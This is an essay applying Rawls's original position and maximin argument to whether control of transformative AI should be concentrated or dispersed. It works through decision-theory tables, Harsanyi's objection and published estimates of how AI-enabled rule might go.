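# Rawls's maximin argument and the control of transformative AI

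## The original position and the maximin rule

The original position is a thought experiment from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which free and rational people must agree on principles for their society from a starting point of equality. Rawls argued that they would secure equal basic liberties before anything else and would refuse to trade those liberties for wealth. Part of his case uses the maximin rule from decision theory, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls thought this a poor rule for most decisions, but he defended it here because he believed that three unusual conditions hold in the original position.

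Rawls's argument bears on who should control transformative AI, a question he never took up. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as industrialisation did. Suppose that expected wealth is highest when one person or a small group controls such systems and nobody else can remove them, and that sharing or checking this control would reduce that wealth. Someone who does not know whether they will be among those in control faces a choice that looks much like the one Rawls described. Whether his reasoning applies depends on whether the three conditions hold for that choice too.

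### What the parties know

Rawls calls the imaginary choosers in the original position the parties. In *Justice as Fairness*, a late restatement of the theory, Rawls (2001) describes them as trustees. Each party represents one citizen and must do as well as possible for that citizen, without weighing other citizens' interests. The parties are rational in the economist's sense, in that they rank their options consistently and prefer effective means to ineffective ones. Rawls also stipulates that they have no envy, spite, strong will to dominate, or unusually high aversion to risk.

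In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) has the parties choose behind a veil of ignorance. No party knows their class, status, intelligence, strength, aims in life, or whether they are by temperament inclined to take risks or to worry. Nor do they know how rich their society is, what its politics are like, or which generation they belong to. Nobody can tell which principle would favour them, so nobody has anything to bargain with, and an argument that convinces one party convinces them all. For practical purposes, the agreement is therefore the choice of a single person picked at random.

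The veil of ignorance prevents the parties from using wealth or power to get better terms. By contrast, the contractors imagined by the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke know exactly who they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls objected that people with that knowledge could agree to a constitution in which only men of property vote, because the rich and powerful can press their advantage on everyone else.

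The parties do know general facts about economics, politics, psychology and how societies organise themselves. They know that resources are moderately scarce and that people disagree about what makes a life good. In the 2001 version they also know that conditions are favourable enough for a constitutional democracy.

Rawls writes that the parties in the original position cannot enumerate the techniques their society may have at its disposal. Taken strictly, this means they do not know whether transformative AI exists, so they can hardly decide who should control it. Rawls provides for such questions in a four-stage sequence, in which the choice of principles is followed by a constitutional convention, legislation and the application of the laws, with more knowledge available at each stage. But the principles are already in force by the time of the convention. The question there would be whether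 concentrated control is compatible with equal liberty, which can be answered without the maximin rule. The maximin argument therefore applies only if the parties in the original position know, as one more general fact about the world, that transformative AI is possible. Giving them this knowledge goes beyond Rawls's text, but it seems a fair extension of it.

### Primary goods and the two principles

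Since the parties do not know their own aims, they need some other measure of how well a life goes under each set of principles. Rawls gives them primary goods, the things people need as free and equal citizens whatever else they want. He lists five kinds: basic rights and liberties; freedom of movement and free choice of occupation; the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of authority; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that let people feel their lives are worth something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "powers" here means the legal and institutional abilities that go with a position, not the mere capacity to affect outcomes or sway other people. On that reading, an office's authority to shut down an AI system would be a primary good, but informal influence over the system's developers would not.

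Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The principle of equal liberty gives everyone the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of basic liberties, compatible with the same scheme for everyone else. The second principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions that all citizens have a fair chance of reaching and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. Rawls calls this last requirement the difference principle.

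Rawls gives special standing to a definite list of liberties, not to liberty in general. He names freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties such as the right to vote and take part in politics, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights covered by the rule of law. He wants the political liberties to be more than formal rights, so that citizens with similar gifts and motivation have roughly the same chance of influencing government policy, whatever their economic class. He also wants inheritance and tax laws that prevent private wealth from accumulating enough to dominate politics.

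Equal liberty has priority over fair opportunity, which has priority over the difference principle. So, in Rawls's own example, a government may not deny a group the vote on the ground that its members would block policies needed for economic growth. As quoted in Pomona College's *The Argument for Rawls's Principles*, Rawls allows a society to restrict basic liberties only for the sake of liberty, and a less than equal liberty must be acceptable to the people who have less of it. He also concedes that societies that cannot yet establish the basic liberties effectively may restrict them, but only as far as this prepares the way for a time when the restrictions are no longer justified. An advocate of temporary emergency control over AI would presumably appeal to this concession, and would then have to show both that equal liberty cannot yet be established and that the emergency powers lead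 back to it.

### Maximin, maximax and expected utility

Maximin is one of several rules for choosing when the result depends on circumstances the chooser does not control. Under maximax, its optimistic opposite, the chooser picks the option whose best outcome is better than that of any other. Under expected utility, the chooser multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the highest sum. If option *i* yields *g*<sub>ij</sub> in circumstance *j*, which has probability *p*<sub>j</sub>, the sum is Σ *p*<sub>j</sub>*g*<sub>ij</sub>.

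Rawls illustrates maximin with a small table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars, for three decisions under three circumstances. No opponent chooses the circumstances. The first three columns below give his numbers. He assigns no probabilities, so the expected gains in the other two columns are calculated from his figures with assumed probabilities, equal in one column and 10, 45 and 45 per cent in the other.

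| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst | Best | Expected gain, equal odds | Expected gain, 10/45/45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 12 | 4.33 | 8.30 |
| d2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 14 | 4.33 | 8.65 |
| d3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6.33 | 6.80 |

Maximin picks d3, because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while the other two decisions could lose $700 or $800. Maximax picks d2, because it offers the largest possible gain, $1,400. Maximizing expected gain also picks d3 if all three circumstances are equally likely. But if circumstance 1 has a probability below about 21 per cent and the other two split the remaining odds evenly, d2 has a higher expected gain than d3. At 10 per cent, the difference is $185.

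But dollars are only a stand-in for value. Suppose that losing $700 or $800 hurts five times as much as the figure suggests, perhaps because the chooser would lose their home. Then d3 has the highest expected utility even at 10 per cent, with no appeal to maximin. Much of the dispute over Rawls is about whether the parties are really using a special rule or are maximising expected utility while assigning very low utilities to the bad outcomes.

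Rawls writes that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty", and he gives a counterexample. One option pays either 0 or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always favours the second option because its worst outcome, 1/*n*, is better than 0. When *n* is 1,000, that means giving up a chance of 1,000 to guarantee at least a thousandth. Rawls agrees that this choice becomes irrational at some point as *n* increases.

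The same difficulty threatens the difference principle, which seems to make the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the rich depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. Rawls replies that such cases do not arise in real societies. With equal liberties and open opportunity in place, he expects competition and the spread of education to keep inequalities from growing excessive. His reply therefore depends on whether he is right about how economies behave.

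### The three conditions

If maximin is usually a bad rule, Rawls needs to explain why it fits the original position. He borrowed the explanation from the economist William Fellner, who had listed the features of a situation that make the rule plausible. Rawls states these features more exactly in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*.

The probability condition holds when the parties have no reliable basis for estimating the likelihood of the social circumstances that would affect the fundamental interests of the people they represent. Maximin takes no account of probabilities, so anyone who uses it needs a reason for leaving them out. Rawls's reason in the 1999 text is that knowledge of likelihoods is impossible, or at best extremely insecure. In 2001 he adds that the condition holds completely when the concept of probability does not even apply.

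The guaranteeable level is Rawls's term for what the chooser can be sure of by following the maximin rule. The guaranteed-minimum condition holds when that level is quite satisfactory, so that it is rational not to care much about what one might gain above it. For Rawls, the guaranteeable level is the position of the least advantaged people in a society that fully realises his two principles, including their liberties, opportunities and share of income. He rejects some readers' interpretation of it as a natural threshold, something like subsistence, below which a person's welfare drops towards minus infinity.

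The unacceptable-outcome condition requires the worst outcomes of all the other options to be significantly below the guaranteeable level. It holds completely when those outcomes are intolerable and one must avoid them if at all possible. Rawls illustrates this with a case short of slavery, in which a sizeable majority benefits from limiting the political liberties and religious freedom of a small, weak minority. A trustee who might be acting for a member of that minority could not permit this, even though a principle that only adds up welfare could.

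That condition requires every rival to have an intolerable worst outcome. If even one rival has a tolerable worst outcome, the condition fails, and the parties need some other reason to reject that rival. So if somebody proposes a form of concentrated control over AI whose worst outcome people could live with, pointing out how terrible other forms might be does not refute the proposal.

Rawls changed how much weight he gave each condition, or at least how he presented it. In *A Theory of Justice*, the ideal case for maximin is one in which all three conditions hold to the highest degree, and he stresses that the veil excludes all knowledge of likelihoods. By 2001 he gives the probability condition a relatively minor role, partly because it raises difficult points in probability theory that he would like to avoid. He now says maximin applies if the unacceptable-outcome condition holds fully,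 the guaranteeable level is reasonably satisfactory, and the probability condition holds at least in part. The later version is much easier to apply to AI because people have some evidence about how rulers with unchecked power behave, which would defeat an argument that required total ignorance.

### Caution without timidity

A common objection is that Rawls got his result by making the parties timid. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, treated the original position as a problem of choice under uncertainty and argued that maximin is irrational as a general rule. Rawls replies that he never disagreed about the general rule, but he denies that the parties' caution comes from their psychology. He says an argument for the difference principle that relied on a great aversion to uncertainty would be very weak.

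The veil of ignorance hides each party's attitude to risk, so Rawls's argument cannot use any such attitude as a premise. He sets out to show that the choice is rational for anyone whose aversion to uncertainty is within the normal range. The parties are cautious because they act as trustees. A trustee who must protect someone's religious convictions, without knowing whether that person belongs to the majority or a minority, may not risk those convictions for the chance of a larger income. In his view, a party who took that risk would show that they did not understand what a religious or moral conviction is.

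Rawls is untroubled by the charge that this is expected utility under another name. He accepts that one can draw a utility curve for the parties that falls steeply below the guaranteeable level and is nearly flat above it, so that the choice maximin recommends also maximises expected utility. But he says such a curve only expresses the interests of free and equal citizens in mathematical form, and almost any conception of justice could be represented this way. His reply seems right as far as it goes, but the dispute is then about the shape of the curve, and someone who thinks more wealth still matters far above the guaranteeable level will draw a different one.

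The finality of the choice is a further reason for caution. The parties agree on permanent principles and there is, in Rawls's phrase, "no second chance". Rawls distinguishes agreeing from merely choosing. A person who gambles can fully intend to do whatever it takes to recover if things go badly, but a person who makes an agreement in good faith has to believe that they could keep it even if the worst happened to them. Rawls calls this burden the strains of commitment, and he thinks people cannot honestly promise to accept a lifelong loss of freedom for the greater benefit of others. The parties are also answerable to their descendants, and people are more reluctant to take great risks for others than for themselves.

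Finality also undercuts the idea that gains and losses will even out. The economist Francis Edgeworth argued that self-interested people would accept maximising utility as a standard for policy, since over many decisions it would probably leave each of them best off. Rawls points out that this works only if the decisions are numerous, small and more or less independent, and if people move between social positions at random or some mechanism spreads the benefits evenly. He gives the example of a country that removes its long-standing tariffs on imported food to help workers in new industries. The change may be right on utilitarian grounds and still permanently shift the relative positions of landowners and industrial workers. Handing transformative AI to a group that nobody can remove would resemble the tariff decision far more than an ordinary year of legislation, and the losers might have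 no later chance to win something back.

### What Rawls used the rule to defend

The main rival to the two principles is average utility, the principle that a society should arrange its institutions to maximize its members' average welfare. This principle can also be defended from behind a veil, because if one assumes an equal chance of being anyone, one's expected utility equals the average. Rawls uses the maximin rule to argue for the two principles instead. He claims that under certain conditions it is rational to be guided by maximin when agreeing on principles for society's basic institutions, that these conditions hold in the original position, and that under them the parties would choose the two principles over average utility. He grants that each premise is open to dispute, and says that the claim about the original position needs the most explanation.

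The maximin argument supports protecting the basic liberties, along with enough income and opportunity to use them, but its support for the difference principle is much weaker. Many writers call that principle "maximin" because it also looks to the worst-off, a confusion Rawls blames on his own earlier exposition. The difference principle is a rule for distributing income and wealth, whereas the maximin rule is a rule of thumb for deciding under uncertainty. Rawls tests the difference principle separately, without the maximin rule, by comparing it with what he calls restricted utility, which maximises average utility while keeping the equal liberties and a social minimum.

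His grounds there are publicity, stability and above all reciprocity. Starting from an equal division, those who gain more should do so on terms that they can justify to those who gain least. In his 1990 preface, Rawls calls this case "less evident" and doubts that it will ever have the force of the argument for equal liberty. He adds that his theory would have achieved its primary aim even if the parties had rejected the difference principle and settled for average utility within the limits of equal liberty and fair opportunity. Applied to AI, the maximin argument therefore supports liberties and a decent minimum, but any view about who should get the rest of the wealth needs other reasons.

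## What the parties would choose between

When AI transforms the economy, people could gain or lose both a share in control over AI and income from it, a distinction similar to the one Rawls's argument makes between liberties and wealth. Control is the power to decide what the most capable systems do, to change or stop them, and to exclude others from doing so. Income could come as wages, dividends or payments from the state. The parties need to consider the two separately because an arrangement can give people plenty of income and no control.

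### Control without income, and income without control

A country could pay every resident a large annual dividend from its AI industry. A retired nurse there could live very well on it and still have no way to change what the AI systems do, or to stop whoever runs them from cancelling the dividend. An official with the legal authority to shut the systems down might earn an ordinary salary and own no shares in any AI company. Owning shares doesn't guarantee control either, since some companies issue shares that pay dividends but carry no votes.

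Rawls's list of primary goods separates the official's authority, which is a power of office, from the nurse's dividend, which is income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains income as an all-purpose means with an exchange value. Some writers on AI use a broader idea of power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts both money and control of versatile technologies as power because people can use them to pursue many different goals. In that sense the nurse has gained power, but she keeps it only as long as somebody else keeps paying her. A measure that added her money to the official's authority would hide this dependence.

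Control of transformative AI also affects income more than the reverse. A group that controls it can change everyone's income whenever it likes. Income buys influence over people who need money, but a group whose AI systems can produce whatever it wants may not need anyone's money.

Rawls drew a related distinction between a capitalist welfare state, which guarantees a minimum income but allows wide gaps in wealth above it, and a property-owning democracy, which spreads the ownership of productive wealth and gives workers more control in the workplace (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*). He thought that a property-owning democracy or a liberal form of market socialism could satisfy his principles, but that a welfare state could not. He feared that a welfare state would produce an underclass that depends on welfare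 and "feels left out and does not participate in the public political culture".

A population living on payments from an AI industry it does not control would be in a similar position, except that nearly everybody would be dependent. Rawls was worried about the poorest people in a rich society, whereas this population might have many times today's income and be content. But part of his concern was that nobody should have to be subservient to someone else's will, and a bigger payment does not fix that. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, raises a similar objection to leaving innovation to private companies and redistributing the proceeds afterwards. He argues that this misses chances to prevent inequality, and that transfers cannot make up for all the damage to people's self-esteem.

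In 2026, private companies hold much of the control over the most capable systems. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) names Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as the most capable and widely used AI agents (systems that can carry out long tasks with little guidance). Both are proprietary and run on their companies' own models. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos Preview model to the general public, citing its ability to find and exploit serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. That may well have been the right decision, but it was the company's to make, and its customers can use its products but don't control them.

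Control is not yet concentrated in one person or a small group whom the rest cannot remove, because the companies compete with each other and governments can regulate them or take them to court. Nor is it fully dispersed, which would require sharing or checking control so thoroughly that no small group could use it against everyone else.

### Is this a question for the original position?

The parties choose principles only for what Rawls calls the basic structure of society: the political constitution, the legal forms of property, the organisation of the economy and the family. People are relatively free to pursue their own aims outside it. If control over AI were only a matter of how some companies run themselves, the parties' principles would have little bearing on it.

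Gabriel argues that AI has become part of the basic structure. He sees major institutions as combinations of people and technology that shape each other, and he points to algorithms that influence who gets parole, a loan, public housing or welfare. He gives two reasons for applying principles of justice to such systems. The first is that they profoundly affect people's life chances. The second is that they now help to maintain or undermine background justice, because they increasingly influence how a person's past choices affect their later opportunities. Background justice means the conditions that keep a long series of individually fair transactions from leaving some people so badly off that they must accept whatever terms the rich and powerful offer.

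His examples are fairly narrow systems inside existing institutions, and he does not discuss who should control transformative AI. But his reasons seem to apply more strongly to transformative AI than to those systems. A group that could decide everyone's income would have a profound effect on their life chances, and nobody could bargain with it on equal terms.

Control over AI has a stronger claim to a place in the basic structure than AI itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an institution belongs there only if social cooperation generally requires it. Rawls leaves out religion, despite its profound effects on people's lives, because many societies manage without an established one. Societies have also managed without AI, so one could reasonably object to counting AI itself. But rules about who may own the most capable systems are property rules, and rules about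 who may command them and who may dismiss the commanders are constitutional rules. Both kinds of rules are already part of the basic structure.

Gabriel also has a fallback argument for AI systems outside the basic structure. He follows the social scientist Langdon Winner in arguing that when a technology's impact is great enough, citizens have a right to be consulted about it and to influence decisions. Otherwise they would cede too much control over the future to private actors, which conflicts with the idea that they are free and equal. He answers the objection that this would crowd out private experimentation by saying that individual liberty depends on regulating whatever could interfere with it. A right to be consulted is much weaker than a right to remove whoever is in charge, so this argument alone would not rule out concentrated control.

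### A matter for the constitution?

Rawls might still place the question at a later stage of his four-stage sequence, most likely the constitutional convention. Delegates there learn about their society's natural resources, level of economic development and political culture, but nothing about individuals, including themselves. Legislators learn the local facts they need for a particular policy. According to *The four-stage sequence* (2014), a reference chapter on Rawls, people at every stage must justify their proposals with premises that all citizens could reasonably accept. A company's private conviction that it alone can be trusted with AI would probably not be such a premise.

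Control of AI and the income from it seem to belong to different stages. Rawls keeps the difference principle out of the constitution and leaves it to legislators, who have the economic facts needed to apply it. Legislators would therefore make most decisions about AI income, such as tax rates and dividends. But Rawls treats a social minimum high enough for people to make use of their liberties as a constitutional essential. Control looks like a constitutional matter, because the constitutional convention settles the powers of government and the rights of citizens.

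Delegates would presumably also know whether their society had transformative AI or was close to it, and they could add rights to fit those circumstances. Rawls doubted that anyone could fully specify the basic liberties without knowing a society's social, economic and technological circumstances, and Gabriel uses this point to suggest adding a right to privacy. One could argue in the same way for a right to help decide who controls AI, although Gabriel does not.

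The best reason to raise the question earlier is that the sequence assumes people in power will obey the constitution. A group with irremovable control over transformative AI could ignore it, and legislatures and courts would work only as far as the group allowed. Deciding whether to permit such a group is therefore more like choosing the principles than drafting another clause about the powers of government. The convention could reject concentrated control without maximin, so the maximin argument is mainly useful to someone who doubts that equal liberty should come first and wants to know why anyone would choose that liberty over much greater wealth.

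The original position also limits how the parties can phrase the question. Rawls requires general principles, without proper names or descriptions rigged to pick out particular people, so the parties cannot consider giving control of AI to a named company or president. They can consider a rule such as "whoever first builds the most capable systems may keep sole control of them", but they would have to judge it knowing that they might represent anyone who lives under it. The rule must also be public, so they cannot choose a scheme that works only if most people don't know about it.

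### What the parties may know about AI

*A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times, as Gabriel notes, so it offers little guidance here. Even if the parties know that transformative AI is possible, as the maximin argument requires, they have no forecast of it. They know only relatively uncontroversial science, and such forecasts are contested. The date of its arrival would also be a historical fact about a particular society, which the veil of ignorance hides from them.

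The parties don't need a forecast, because they can choose a rule that applies only if a society builds transformative AI. The veil hides their generation, so any of them might represent someone living under that rule.

A harder problem concerns what Rawls calls the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make cooperation possible and necessary. They include moderate scarcity, rough similarity in people's mental and physical faculties, and everyone's vulnerability to the united force of others. The parties know these as general facts. But a group with irremovable control over transformative AI might be safe from everybody else combined. If we take Rawls literally, the parties would believe that such a group cannot exist, and would have no reason to guard against it.

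It makes more sense to suppose that the circumstances of justice hold when the principles take effect and that a bad choice could end those circumstances. This changes Rawls's set-up, and a critic could fairly say that he did not design his theory for a world in which one group no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

Another option is to drop the imaginary parties. *the singularity is a veil of ignorance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uncertainty about advanced AI already puts real people in something like the original position. The more change Americans expect, the less they can count on their country's present advantages, and the closer their expected income should move to the world median, which the post puts at $3,500 a year. Self-interest would then give them a reason to care how a random person fares. This neatly avoids arguing about what the parties know, but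 some real people know more about their prospects than others. The founder of a leading AI company has a far better chance than a farm worker of ending up in control, and both of them know it. Rawls wanted to keep this kind of knowledge from influencing the agreement.

### One society or the whole world

Rawls first applies the original position to a single society, and then, in *The Law of Peoples*, to relations between societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* explains that the parties in the second case represent whole peoples, not individuals, and that each people has the same number of representatives whatever its population. They agree on principles such as independence, non-intervention, human rights and a duty to assist societies too burdened to establish decent institutions, but not on a global difference principle.

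Pogge, in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, contrasts this approach with a single global original position, in which the parties could even ask whether there should be states at all. Charles Beitz, Brian Barry, Thomas Scanlon, David Richards and Pogge have all proposed versions of the global approach. The main argument for it is that people do not choose their country any more than they choose their parents' class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, many commentators therefore find it inconsistent of Rawls to condemn inequalities within a country while permitting similar ones between countries.

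Whom the parties represent matters a great deal for AI. Suppose one democracy gains control over transformative AI, shares that control among its own citizens and uses it to dominate everyone else. Parties who represent only that country's citizens could count this as dispersed control, and nobody in the original position would represent the people abroad.

Representatives of peoples would object to one people dominating another, but they might tolerate concentrated control within a people. Rawls lets non-democratic societies into the agreement if they respect human rights and have a conception of justice that benefits all their members. Morris's dissertation, *Global Justice as Fairness*, takes a middle position, with a global original position whose principles protect peoples from domination. This would rule out the domineering democracy, but it still mainly protects peoples.

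A global original position of individuals fits the question best, because a group that cannot be removed from control of transformative AI could affect people everywhere. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) also treats AI that far exceeds human abilities as a problem for global policy. Rawls would not have accepted a global original position of individuals, so the argument is Rawlsian only in method.

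The individuals the parties represent need not be human. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could in principle count as a person in Rawls's sense, even without conscious experience, if it had the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They do not think any current system has these capacities. If one ever did, a party might turn out to represent it, and would then see the power to alter or stop AI systems very differently. The comparison below assumes that everyone represented is human.

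### Three arrangements

Suppose the parties must choose between concentrated control with no guarantee (A), dispersed control (B), and concentrated control with a promise that nobody's income will fall below a floor (C). The table gives invented figures for the annual income of people outside the controlling group, as a multiple of today's typical income. Suppose also that all these people receive the same amount. If today's typical income is $3,500 a year, 30 means $105,000 and 0.1 means $350, or less than a dollar a day.

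| Arrangement | Good controller | Bad controller, promise kept | Bad controller, promise broken | Worst outcome | Can people remove those in control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: concentrated control, no guarantee | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| B: dispersed control | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| C: concentrated control, promised floor | 95 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |

A and C give people more than B under a good controller because of the starting assumption that sharing or checking control reduces wealth. The two bad-controller columns are the same for A because only C includes a promise. B gives people 30 in every column because no single controller decides what they get. This leaves out the possibility that dispersed control itself leads to a catastrophe.

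Maximin picks B, since B's worst outcome is 30 and the worst outcome of both A and C is 0.1. Even if the promise in C were certain to be kept, C's worst outcome would be 10 and maximin would still pick B. Whether people would have to reject an income of 10 is a separate question.

The result depends very little on the numbers. Maximin would still rank B above A if B yielded only 0.2, though hardly anyone would prefer that to a good chance of 100. Rawls admitted this weakness with his own example of a tiny guaranteed gain, and it is why he needed the three conditions. A rule that takes probabilities into account could rank A above B.

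The table also leaves out the controllers' own incomes, which could be enormous. A party might turn out to represent one of the controllers, but maximin ranks options only by their worst position.

The last column is there because incomes do not show what people lose under A even if the controller is good. They have 100 times today's typical income but have given up political liberties that Rawls would not trade for any amount of wealth. They also have no protection if the controller changes or a worse one takes over. Under B, people can dismiss officials who abuse their share of control before the damage becomes permanent, and the steady 30 in the table depends on this power.

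## Whether the probabilities are unknowable

Maximin picks dispersed control in that comparison regardless of how likely a bad controller is. Rawls justifies ignoring that likelihood by appealing to the probability condition. Whether the condition holds for AI depends on which probabilities one means. The parties do not know which person they represent. They also do not know what will happen once somebody controls transformative AI, and on that question they are in much the same position as everyone alive today.

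Pomona College's class handout *Utilitarianism and the original position* separates these two kinds of ignorance and quotes Rawls on each. Rawls discusses the chance of being a particular person when he criticises average utility, but his formal statement of the probability condition is about the social circumstances that affect people's fundamental interests. So anyone who uses the condition to argue against concentrated control has to show that nobody can reliably estimate how such control would turn out, and not only that the veil hides identities.

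### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi thought that a person who doesn't know who they will be should assume an equal chance of being each member of society. He had worked out this approach before Rawls first published on the subject. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, he argues that parties who maximise expected utility would arrive at a satisfactory utilitarian morality.

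Rawls reconstructs the reasoning in steps, partly following the economist William Vickrey. Someone is choosing which of several societies to join. If she knows her own talents and how each society rewards them, she can work out roughly how well she will do and needs no probabilities. If she is unsure which position she will reach, she can estimate her chance of each and calculate her expected welfare. If she knows nothing about herself or these societies and assumes an equal chance of being any of a society's *n* members, her expected welfare is the society's average, Σ *u*<sub>i</sub>/*n*, where *u*<sub>i</sub> is the welfare of member *i*. In the last step, she no longer assumes that everyone wants the same things, and imagines an equal chance of being each person, with that person's preferences.

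The equal odds come from the principle of insufficient reason, under which a chooser should treat possibilities as equally likely when no evidence favours one over another. Rawls cites Laplace's example of two urns with different mixtures of black and red balls. Someone with no idea which urn is in front of them should start by giving each the same chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle is attractive partly because it lets a chooser apply one rule to every decision, however little they know.

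If one person ruled the whole world, a party who made this assumption would have about one chance in eight billion of representing the ruler, so the ruler's fortune would add very little to the party's prospects. An income of $1 trillion a year for the ruler would add $125 to everyone's expected income. To add $3,500, the world median used earlier, the ruler would need $28 trillion a year, even if a dollar were worth as much to the ruler as to someone destitute. The odds get worse if the regime lasts, because the veil also hides which generation a party represents.

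The result barely depends on the odds being exactly equal. A party who believed they were a thousand times more likely than average to represent the ruler would still put the chance at only one in eight million. So any appeal concentrated control has for the parties must come almost entirely from how the ruled would live, rather than from the hope of ruling.

### Why Rawls rejects the equal chance

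Rawls objects that nothing the parties know supports equal odds. The newcomer based her earlier estimates on knowledge of her abilities and of the societies she could join, but by the last step she no longer has that knowledge. He calls the remaining numbers "as-if probabilities" and says that relying on them is an indirect way of stipulating the utility principle. He thinks a probability needs some basis, though this can be reasonable beliefs about the strength of the various tendencies in a situation rather than statistics.

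He also doubts that the final sum means anything. Normally a person calculates expected utility by valuing every outcome according to their own preferences. Here the party would value each outcome by the preferences of the person living it, judging the ruler's life by the ruler's love of command and a dissident's life by the dissident's hatred of it. A party who chose this way would have no aims of their own, whereas Rawls's parties have settled interests to protect, although they don't know the details. The calculation above avoids this problem only because it counts income, which is useful to nearly everyone, and leaves out any pleasure the ruler takes in ruling.

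Rawls imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the greatest average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen the average principle even at the risk of being a slave himself. Rawls thinks he can't dismiss this argument, or Harsanyi's, by replying that nobody ever ran that risk, because his own agreement is hypothetical too. He has to do something harder and show that the parties would reject the slaveholder's principle. A sole ruler who said that everyone had had the same one-in-eight-billion chance of ruling would be making a similar argument, which would need the same kind of answer.

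Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement is about moral ideals more than decision theory. Harsanyi assigns equal odds to occupying each social position, which expresses an ideal of impersonality, whereas Rawls's refusal to assign odds expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. This seems right about social positions, because no lottery for them ever took place and so no evidence could reveal its odds. Evidence can, however, bear on what people would do with unchecked control over AI.

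### Published estimates

The parties are comparing what would happen under each arrangement, so they mainly need to estimate the chance that things would go badly if a few people ruled by means of AI. The chance that a few people come to rule this way is more relevant to how urgently real societies need a policy on it.

*Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, discusses how such rule might arise. It calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely", including the replacement of human workers and feedback loops that give one developer a large lead. It also lists reasons why power might stay dispersed. For example, an acceleration in AI research might fizzle out and let competitors catch up, or commercial competition might give everyone access to very capable systems. Experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about whether the most important danger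 is seizures of power, concentrated wealth or interference with what people know. One reader could reasonably take "decently likely" to mean 30 per cent and another 70 per cent, and it describes some of the causes, not the final result.

A 2026 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on AI safety, estimates a 90 to 99 per cent chance of good or very good long-term outcomes if one person gains secure control of superintelligent AI, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of very bad ones. Its author reasons that secure power tends to improve people. These figures are one person's judgement, informed by reading in psychology. The post grew out of an exchange with another writer who thinks that rule by one or a few people would probably be terrible.

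The invented incomes from the earlier table give some idea of how much these differences matter. Income is 100 or 0.1 under concentrated control with no guarantee (A), depending on the controller, and 30 either way under dispersed control (B). How likely a bad controller must be before a party prefers B to A depends heavily on how that party values income.

| How a party values income | A has the higher expected value if the chance of a bad controller is below |
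|---|---|
| Every extra dollar counts the same | 70% |
| Every doubling counts the same | 17% |
| Every doubling counts half as much as the one before | 0.2% |

A party who took the post's figure as the chance of a bad controller would choose A in the first two cases and B in the third. But the figure fits the table only loosely. The post's 1 to 10 per cent covers only outcomes far worse than poverty, such as a sadist in permanent control, and the table counts only income, so it omits the loss of political liberty.

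### Unreliable or only imprecise?

A range of 1 to 10 per cent is imprecise, but someone might still be able to act on it. In every row of the table, 1 per cent and 10 per cent lead to the same choice, so a more exact figure would not change it. Some decision theorists handle such cases with imprecise probabilities, which replace a single probability distribution with a set of them. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes the chooser in this approach as still working from a fixed list of possible states of the world but placing several distributions on it.

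One cautious rule judges each option by the lowest expected value that any distribution in such a set gives it. If the chance of a bad controller lies between 1 and 10 per cent, A's lowest expected income is about 90, well above B's 30. If the chance lies between 1 and 90 per cent, A's lowest is about 10, and the rule favours B. If the set contains every possible distribution, each option's lowest expected value is its worst outcome, and the rule becomes maximin. The rule therefore comes closer to maximin as the evidence rules out fewer distributions. Rawls did not put it this way, but this gives a fairly clear meaning to his later view that the probability condition can hold in part.

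Unreliability is a different problem, in which the evidence doesn't support even the range. Disagreement alone doesn't prove this, since forecasters may have seen different evidence and could then narrow the gap by sharing it. On AI-enabled rule, though, the optimist and the pessimist can look at the same history of despots and disagree about whether it is evidence about a ruler whom nobody can threaten. The LessWrong author calls the post's uncertainty relatively well calibrated, but concedes that its guesses are no more reliable than the intuitions it criticises, and says that almost nobody else has analysed the question closely.

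Expert surveys on AI have a similar weakness. 80,000 Hours reports a survey in which leading AI researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of being able to automate all human tasks by 2047, but all human occupations only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two questions are close to the same. New evidence might well move both dates, but it wouldn't explain why one group gave answers 69 years apart. If the wording of a question can shift forecasts of AI's abilities this much, forecasts of how AI's owners would govern deserve even less trust.

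Rawls goes further in his 2001 restatement and doubts that even the historical record would help the parties. They know their society has the resources for a constitutional democracy, but not whether it has the political will. He mentions Germany between 1870 and 1945, which had a strong economy and educated citizens but, in his view, no will for democracy. He also does not think democracy is improbable just because history contains more dictatorships and aristocracies than democracies.

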